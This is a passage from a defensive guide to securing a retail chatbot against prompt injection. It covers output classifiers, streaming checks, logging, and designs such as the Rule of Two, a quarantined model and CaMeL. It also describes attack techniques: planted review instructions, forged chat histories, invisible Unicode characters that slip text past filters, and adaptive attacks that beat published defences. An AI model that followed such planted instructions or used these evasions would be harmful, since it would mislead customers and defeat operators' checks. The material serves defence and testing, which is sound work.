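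Bad answers are rare on most sites, so even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a large retailer sends 100,000 answers a day, of which 100 are bad, and its classifier detects 95 percent of bad answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones. Each day it would flag 95 bad answers and 999 good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
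| Good answers | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The chance that a flagged answer is really bad is

$$\frac{95}{95+999} \approx 8.7\%$$

so about eleven out of twelve flags are false alarms. If an employee takes 30 seconds to review each, the day's flags need about nine hours of work. For half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent. The five bad answers that get through also recur every day. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) makes this point about business systems in general: at high volume, any detector that misses some errors will let unsupported answers out.

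The 95 percent in this example is generous. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a small safety classifier and set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 1 percent of safe text. On average, it then caught only 40 percent of unsafe text. When the model reasoned before giving its verdict, it caught only 13.8 percent, even though its overall accuracy improved. With reasoning, it assigned almost full confidence to its wrong verdicts as well as its right ones, so no threshold could separate them. At these rates, the retailer's check would catch 40 of the 100 bad answers without reasoning and about 14 with it.

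The false-alarm rate may also be higher than 1 percent. *PGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, tested six safety classifiers on the responses in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The classifiers flagged between 1.4 and 10.4 percent of responses to harmless conversations. At those rates, the retailer's check would flag roughly 1,400 to 10,400 good answers a day. Questions about stoves are probably less likely to cause false alarms than open conversation, though a question such as "how do I light the gas?" might still cause one.

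A second, slower classifier can review the flagged answers. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep the flag on 90 of the 95 bad answers and only 10 of the 999 good ones. In practice, classifiers often make mistakes on the same answers, so the gain would be smaller. *PGuard* proposes a similar arrangement, in which a fast check reads everything and passes only flagged text to a slower model.

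A shop can also use simpler checks for off-topic answers. Larkfield's chatbot never needs to write code, so a rule that blocks code would stop someone from using it as a free programming assistant. The server's response should match the risk. If an answer is mildly suspicious, the server can ask the model for a new draft or show a link to the help pages, which would bother an honest customer much less than an accusation of misuse.

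### Text the customer has already read

All these checks are simplest when the server has the whole answer. If the chat window streams the answer, the server must either hold text back until a check finishes or show text that it may later withdraw. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) uses "full detection" for checking a complete answer and "partial detection" for stopping one midway.

Suppose the model writes *r* characters per second, the software checks the text after every *n* new characters, and each check takes *t* seconds. If the server holds each piece until its check finishes, the first text arrives later by about

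$$\frac{n}{r}+t \text{ seconds}$$

If it shows the text immediately and checks in the background, the customer may see up to about

$$n+rt \text{ characters}$$

from the start of a bad piece before it disappears. With 200 characters per second, a check every 50 characters and 0.1 seconds per check, holding the text adds 0.35 seconds, while showing it at once exposes up to 70 characters. A telephone number needs about 12.

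AWS offers both methods in Bedrock, its service for running models from several companies. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default is to hold each piece until the check is complete. For Bedrock's agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks. A longer interval adds delay, but it needs fewer checks and gives the checker more context. A claim about refunds, for example, may make no sense until the end of the sentence. As with sanitising, each check should cover all the text so far.

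tianpan.co's *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026), a post on a software developer's blog, describes showing text first as the common default. When a check fails, the server cancels the rest of the answer and the chat window removes what is already there. The post quotes a warning in OpenAI's guide that "violative content may briefly appear before guardrails trigger". That may be long enough for Ana to copy a number or take a screenshot.

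Some classifiers are designed to intervene before the harmful part of an answer appears. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained one by generating several possible continuations of each unfinished answer and scoring how harmful they were. The classifier learned to predict the average score. On 813 unsafe answers, it intervened by the end of the first unsafe sentence in 92.6 percent of cases, intervened late in 2.5 percent and missed 4.9 percent. However, an intervention counted as on time can still come after the customer has read most of that sentence.

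*PGuard* detects unsafe answers by reading the answering model's internal activity, which adds only about 1 to 2 percent to the cost of serving a large model. A large separate classifier can raise the total cost to 2.7 times that of the model alone. Of the unsafe answers that *PGuard* caught, it flagged 86.3 percent within the first tenth of the text. An operator needs access to the model's internals to use *PGuard*, so it wouldn't work for Larkfield, which rents its model from a provider.

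Results like these don't carry over to factual errors. A check can usually recognize instructions for making a weapon early in the text, but it can't tell from "You can return your Tern within" whether the next number will be 30 or 40. Larkfield should therefore hold back at least a full sentence for a grounding check. Since its answers are short, it could hold back the whole answer. At 200 characters per second, a 400-character answer takes two seconds to write, and Ana can watch a progress indicator until the answer appears.

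If the server withdraws an answer, the chat window should tell the customer what was wrong with it. A message such as "We removed a telephone number that isn't ours. Please don't call it" is more useful than an empty box. The server should also remove the withdrawn text from the conversation it sends to the model, or the model may repeat it in the next reply. Withdrawing an answer can't undo a request the browser has already sent for an image in that answer.

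### Hidden characters

A check can also fail because the text it reads differs from the text on Ana's screen. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes invisible characters and others that change how their neighbours appear. If the model copies text that an attacker planted, the attacker can use these characters to get it past a filter.

| What the answer contains | What a simple filter finds | What Ana sees |
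|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters between the digits of a blocked telephone number | Separate digits that don't match the blocklist | The whole number |
| A character that reverses the direction of text | A harmless number | The same digits in the opposite order |
| Letters from another alphabet that look like Latin ones | An unknown word | A familiar brand name |
| Markdown symbols in the middle of a word | Two fragments | One word, partly in bold |

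Invisible characters can also carry a message that Ana never sees. If she pastes the answer into another AI assistant, that assistant may read the message as an instruction.

The server should finish preparing the text before checking it, so that the checks cover what the customer will see. First it fills in the placeholders, because a value from the database could contain something a customer typed. Then it converts the Markdown, removes dangerous HTML and extracts the visible text. It cleans up the characters, runs the checks on the result and sends exactly that version to the browser. If any later step changes the text, the server has to check it again. A browser script that edits or reformats the answer after it arrives would show the customer text that the server hasn't checked.

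Cleaning can damage legitimate text. One standard conversion replaces unusual characters with ordinary equivalents, including a raised 2 with a normal one, so "10²" becomes "102". Some emoji and some languages, such as Persian, need invisible characters that control joining, and Arabic and Hebrew text sometimes needs direction marks. A shop that answers only in English can allow a short list of characters and refuse the rest, but one that serves several languages needs a separate list for each.

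### Keeping a record of what appeared

Suppose Ana complains in March that the chatbot gave her a fraudulent refund number in January. Larkfield needs to find out whether it did, where the number came from and why the checks let it through. The model's raw output can't settle this, because the server may have filled in values, removed a sentence or withdrawn the answer afterwards. For each answer, the server should store:

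- the question, the session and the time;
- the retrieved passages, with their versions and author labels;
- the versions of the model, the system prompt and the software that displays the answer;
- the model's draft and the values the server filled in;
- the result of each check and the threshold that applied;
- the exact text it sent, with the time of any withdrawal.

If the record shows that the server sent the number at 14:02:07 and withdrew it at 14:02:09, Ana had two seconds to read it, and her complaint is plausible. Deleting withdrawn text from the log would remove the evidence supporting her complaint.

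The checker's reasons are worth keeping too, because a reviewer has nothing to examine if the checker returns only "pass". The system Hobbs and Hinson describe stores every model's verdict on each part of a claim, so a reviewer can later see which models approved it.

The records need little storage. Ten retrieved passages of 600 tokens each take up about 24 kilobytes in English, and a server can store each version of a passage once and refer to it by number. Privacy is the harder problem because the records contain customers' questions and possibly their orders. Larkfield should remove payment details, limit which staff can read the records, and delete them once the period for complaints has passed.

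A chain of tags, like the one for conversation history, makes later changes to the records detectable. But Larkfield holds the secret key, so it could rewrite an old record and recompute every tag from that point on. To rule this out, Larkfield can send each day's final tag to an outside timestamping service, or email Ana a transcript when the chat ends.

Even a complete record proves only what the server sent. A malicious script or a browser extension could have changed the answer on Ana's screen. A confirmation from her browser wouldn't prove what she saw, because whoever controls the browser can forge it. If her screenshot shows a number that appears nowhere in Larkfield's records, the shop should check the scripts that ran on the page that day before it accuses her of faking the screenshot.

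## Designing and testing for a model that can be misled

The checks on Larkfield's answers and tool calls take work to build, and a shop might hope that better models will make them unnecessary. Some argue that training and filters can make successful prompt injection rare enough for operators to tolerate, much as shops accept some card fraud. Others argue that a low average rate is poor protection because attackers choose what the model reads and can keep trying, so the system around the model has to stay safe even when the model is fooled.

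### What training and filters have achieved

Results from the newest models support the first view. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of indirect injections in internal tests, up from 96.23 percent for the previous generation. The failure rate fell about 18-fold. OpenAI had trained the model against an automated attacker that looked for instructions the model would follow.

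The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people attack AI agents. It has built a benchmark from about 1,800 attacks that worked on several models. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a scenario, as OpenAI and Anthropic reported it in their September 2026 system cards.

| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
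| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The companies used slightly different sets of attacks, and Astra had its safeguards on while the Claude models had no filters specific to injection, so small differences between their results mean little. In the scenarios closest to a shop's chatbot, where an agent calls tools, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.0 percent. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so these figures are no longer the latest. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the new model's system card.

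Anthropic's products use one classifier to check the results of tool calls for injected instructions and a second that can block dangerous calls. In a test of 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without these classifiers, and none succeeded with them. However, the testers had developed the attacks against an older model.

### What happens when attackers adapt

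A benchmark is a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can change an attack that fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who did this. Some of the attackers were programs that used the result of each attack to improve the next one. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 people. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero.

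| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off text with special delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a classifier to detect injected text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again on a dummy task and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

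Spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as few as 1 percent of the benchmark's fixed attacks. One attack that beat sandwiching presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request didn't help, because the harmful action appeared to be part of carrying out that request.

These attackers had advantages that someone posting a review on Larkfield's site wouldn't have. In the tests of classifiers, for instance, the program could see the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. But the human attackers had only limited feedback, and between them they succeeded in every one of a selected group of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, but they object to treating a good score on known attacks as proof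 of safety.

Anthropic cites the same paper as a reason to test its models against adaptive attackers. A new version of Gray Swan's automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded at least once in 38 of them against Fable 5.1, and in 36 when Anthropic's injection filter was on. But the filter cut the share of successful attempts from 57 to 13 percent.

All the successful attacks without the filter came from requests that another safety classifier had passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but the classifier chose which requests to pass on, so the attacks in the requests Fable 5.1 answered may have been easier to resist. The same attacker succeeded in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5.

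Anthropic calls this test highly permissive. The attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios, whereas real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and risk detection if they try too often. These limits offer less protection to a shop that uses a popular plugin, because an attacker can often identify the plugin from the page, install a copy and practise on it. Most of the system prompts that Kaya and colleagues extracted from live sites were close to public templates, so the copy might behave much like the original.

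Vulnerability to attack depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8 percent for a single attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th. In its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, the security vendor PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, although it has a commercial interest in finding them.

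The second view is more convincing for refunds and account changes, because a few lines of code can refuse an unknown card every time and no training result offers that guarantee. A shop has to rely more on the model for the wording of an answer, because no simple rule can separate a planted opinion about a stove from an honest one. Larkfield should therefore choose a model that resists injection well and still restrict what that model can do.

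### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a way to choose those restrictions. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties must not act without a person's approval or another reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's three ingredients of a data leak, but property C also covers actions such as issuing a refund, which can do harm without leaking data.

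Larkfield can comply by giving up any one of the three.

| Property left out | What the chatbot can do |
|---|---|
| A | Look up Ana's order and request a refund, reading only staff-written pages and clean records |
| B | Summarise reviews and search the web for any visitor, with no access to accounts |
| C | Read both reviews and Ana's order, but only display text, with no outside images and no tools that change anything |

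An agent can move between these setups if the server starts a new session. Ana might ask what reviewers think of the Tern and then request a refund. The server would handle the refund in a session that contains neither the reviews nor the earlier answers, since an answer can repeat a planted instruction. The chatbot would lose the context of the conversation, so Ana might have to name the stove again.

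The rule is harder to apply to a public chatbot than it looks, because any visitor may be an attacker. In its example of a travel assistant, Meta treats web pages as untrustworthy input, but not the user's own request. That is reasonable only if the server limits each user to their own account. Otherwise, the user's messages are untrustworthy input too.

Meta published the rule less than six months before attackers began taking over Instagram accounts through its support assistant. Under the rule, the assistant needed a reliable check on its actions, such as the email address comparison it lacked.

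Meta lists other limits. Users may approve a warning without reading it, and the rule doesn't prevent false statements in an answer. Larkfield could follow the rule perfectly and still give Ana a fraudster's telephone number.

### A model that reads but cannot act

A shop that wants its chatbot to read reviews and use tools in the same conversation can divide the work between two models. Willison proposed this arrangement, known as the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model can call tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary code passes results between them.

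For example, Ana asks for a summary of the Tern's reviews and the status of her order. The privileged model starts both tasks but never receives the text of a review. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the code stores it under a name such as SUMMARY-1. The privileged model puts that name in its reply, and the code replaces the name with the summary before Ana sees the reply. If a review contains an instruction to cancel Ana's order, only the quarantined model receives it, and that model can't cancel orders.

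The summary may still be false. The separation also weakens if the privileged model has to act on what the reviews contain. In that case, the quarantined model should return only a score or one item from a fixed list, because any free text the privileged model reads can contain an attacker's instructions.

A planted value can also do harm without reaching the privileged model. If the plan is to send a parcel to whatever address the quarantined model finds in a customer's note, an attacker can redirect the parcel just by changing the address.

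### CaMeL and the origin of each value

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, records where every value came from. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes CaMeL as stronger isolation than marking untrusted text, because it separates planning from data processing and checks the values that tools receive.

Suppose Ana writes, "Order the spare part that reviewers recommend for a leaking Tern, and send it to my home." The privileged model sees only her message and turns it into a short program:

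1. Get the reviews of the Tern.
2. Have the quarantined model find the part they recommend.
3. Get Ana's address from her account.
4. Order that part for that address.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. A review can't add a fifth step, because the model that wrote the program never read the review.

The interpreter also gives each value a set of sources, *S*. If it computes a new value from several others, the new value inherits all their sources:

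$$S\big(f(x_1,\dots,x_n)\big)=S(x_1)\cup\dots\cup S(x_n)$$

Larkfield's policy lists the permitted sources *P_i* for each argument of a tool. In simplified form, the interpreter makes the call only if

$$S(x_i)\subseteq P_i \quad \text{for every argument } x_i$$

| Argument of the order | Its sources | Permitted sources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Ana's account | Ana's account | Passes |
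| Part | Ana's message, reviews | Ana's message, Larkfield's catalogue | Fails |

The order stops because the choice of part depends on reviews. Larkfield could let Ana confirm the part, which would make her the source of the choice. CaMeL also records who may read each value, so a policy can stop a program from emailing Ana's address to an outsider.

With this protection, the agent completes fewer tasks and uses more tokens. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the published results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. With OpenAI's o3 as the model, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for the undefended agent. No injection succeeded among the kinds of attack CaMeL is designed to stop. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, so a chatbot that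 costs $100 a month in tokens would cost about $280.

The CaMeL paper shows that information can still escape indirectly. If a program contacts a supplier only when a private note mentions a faulty valve, the supplier learns something about the note from the contact alone, even though the program copied none of its text.

The source labels also have to be right. If Ana pastes a stranger's message into the chat, the system treats it as her own words. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a similar design, FIDES, treats text as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

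### Newer designs, and how little anyone has attacked them

Research since CaMeL has gone in two main directions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) separates defences that track the flow of information from those that restrict tool calls by written rules. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* belongs to the first group and presents FLOWSEAL, designed to prevent leaks of private data. *PACE* (October 2026) combines records of where data came from with limits on what an agent may do, as CaMeL does.

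Progent belongs to the second group. It checks each tool call against rules that a person or a model has written, such as one that limits refunds to the price paid. It can run as a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools, so developers don't have to rebuild the agent. Its designers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that the evidence for such designs comes mostly from fixed benchmarks, the kind of test that made the 12 defences look strong. They therefore attacked Progent, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the attacks' average success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent over three runs. An attack written with the defence in mind did no better, succeeding 2.6 percent of the time. They describe this as one small data point because they used a weak model and a single attack template.

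These designs should still resist attacks better than filters, because ordinary code enforces the rules. But an attacker can look for a harmful action that the rules permit. If Larkfield's rules allow any refund up to the price paid, a misled model could still refund a stove that the customer never returned.

### What a small shop can use

| Design | Who can set it up | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of Two, by leaving out reviews or tools | The shop, in the plugin's settings | Fewer features |
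| Rules for each tool call | The tool's developer | Writing the rules and keeping them current |
| Quarantined model | A developer with control over the model calls | Extra model calls and less natural answers |
| CaMeL | An engineering team | More tokens, some failed tasks and a policy for every tool |

A shop that only configures a plugin should start with the first row. Kaya and colleagues don't expect plugin makers to adopt the stronger defences, because of the engineering work and the extra model costs. A shop without developers would therefore struggle to secure a chatbot that both reads reviews and issues refunds, and would do better to link customers to an ordinary returns form.

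A larger retailer might find CaMeL worthwhile for an assistant that works across email, orders and suppliers. For a chatbot with three tools, careful rules on each tool are probably enough.

### How many times to repeat a test

The formula for planted text that a model reads again and again also applies to testing. If an attack succeeds 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

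$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

Real attempts aren't fully independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for Claude Opus 4.5 against Gray Swan's adaptive attacker in coding environments. The next table compares those results with the formula.

| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The gap probably arises because an average hides differences between scenarios. An attack may work often in some scenarios and almost never in others, where repeating it doesn't help much. The formula can therefore overstate the risk over many attempts, but the measured risk still rose more than 13-fold.

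Testers can use the same arithmetic to decide how many runs they need. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* runs is $(1-p)^n$. For a rate of 1 percent, it takes 299 runs for this chance to fall below 5 percent.

Suppose Larkfield tests one planted review 300 times on a copy of its site, and the chatbot follows the review's instruction six times, a measured rate of 2 percent. If 40 customers ask about that stove in a day, the chance that at least one gets the attacker's answer is about 55 percent.

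### Testing like an attacker, from the review to the screen

Repeating one attack tests a defence against that attack only. Testers should know how the defence works and rewrite any attack that it stops. Nasr and colleagues advise the people who build a defence to spend time trying to break it by hand, since they often know its weak points best. For Larkfield, a developer could spend a day doing this with the system prompt and tool rules to hand.

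Tests should follow the whole path an attack would take. On a copy of the site with invented customers, testers can post a review containing a harmless made-up telephone number and let the crawler collect it. They then ask ordinary questions as a customer and look for the number in the retrieved passages, the model's draft, the displayed answer and any requests the browser sends, which shows which stage failed. They should also send requests with a forged conversation history and try to use each tool on another customer's account.

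Testers should judge whether an attack succeeded by what happened, such as whether a refund appears in the test database. Nasr and colleagues found that models used as judges can be unreliable and that attacks can fool them too. The test should also include ordinary customer questions, or a chatbot that refuses everything will get a perfect score.

Testers also have to record which model answered and its settings. In Anthropic's first round of coding tests, 95 percent of the valid responses to requests sent to Fable 5.1 came from Opus 4.8, so the result mostly reflected the older model. Gray Swan corrected earlier results because a change in a default setting had left the models' reasoning on in runs labelled as having it off. Larkfield should repeat its tests whenever the model, the plugin or the system prompt changes.

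### What the operator can see

An operator can't investigate an attack that its dashboard doesn't show. Kaya and colleagues found that none of the eight plugins that accepted forged histories displayed the forged messages to the operator. The dashboards showed the chatbot's original greeting even if the attacker had deleted or replaced it, and omitted all system messages. Larkfield would see a normal greeting, a short question and a strange answer, and might blame the model.

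Retrieved text was almost as hard to find. Only two of the 15 plugins that could collect customers' text showed the retrieved passages in their dashboards. Operators using five others could find the passages in the model provider's logs. Operators using the remaining eight, including the most popular plugin, couldn't find them in either place.

Larkfield's own server can fill part of the gap by logging each tool call, including those it refuses. A refused refund to an unknown card may be the first sign that someone has misled the model, so the server should alert staff if it refuses several in a day. The logs will contain attackers' text, so staff should not give them to an AI assistant that has tools.

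### Who has to fix what

Three parties share responsibility. The model provider trains the model to rank its sources, the plugin maker assigns each text a role, and the operator chooses the data and tools. Better training by the provider may not help on a site whose plugin puts reviews in the system role.

| Fault | Who can correct it | What Larkfield can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows a planted instruction | The provider, but only in part | Limit the data and tools the model can reach |
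| The plugin gives reviews the system role | The plugin maker | Leave reviews out of the knowledge base |
| The plugin trusts the browser's history | The plugin maker | Turn off tools or change plugins |
| A refund tool accepts any card | The tool's developer | Turn off the tool |

Providers expect their customers to do much of this work. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent may take, and that they must verify whom the agent is acting for. This is good advice for a company with a security team, but a shop that installed a plugin in an afternoon has nobody to follow it, so the plugin maker needs to build these checks in.

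Suppliers don't always agree that a weakness is theirs to fix. One plugin maker defended editable histories as a feature that some sites need, and Meta maintained that its AI tool had worked as intended when the code behind it gave away accounts. Security reporting has also focused on more familiar flaws. Kaya and colleagues note that the two most popular WordPress plugins in their study each had more than ten entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, for problems such as SQL injection. Yet for nearly two years nobody noticed that chatbot plugins failed to check the conversation history.

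If Larkfield reports only that the model followed an attacker's instruction, the plugin maker can reasonably reply that every language model has this weakness, and no supplier can fully remove it. Larkfield should report the fault in the ordinary software, such as the plugin accepting a system message from the browser or the refund tool not checking the card. The report should include the request that triggers the fault and the result, so that the supplier can correct the fault without waiting for a better model.
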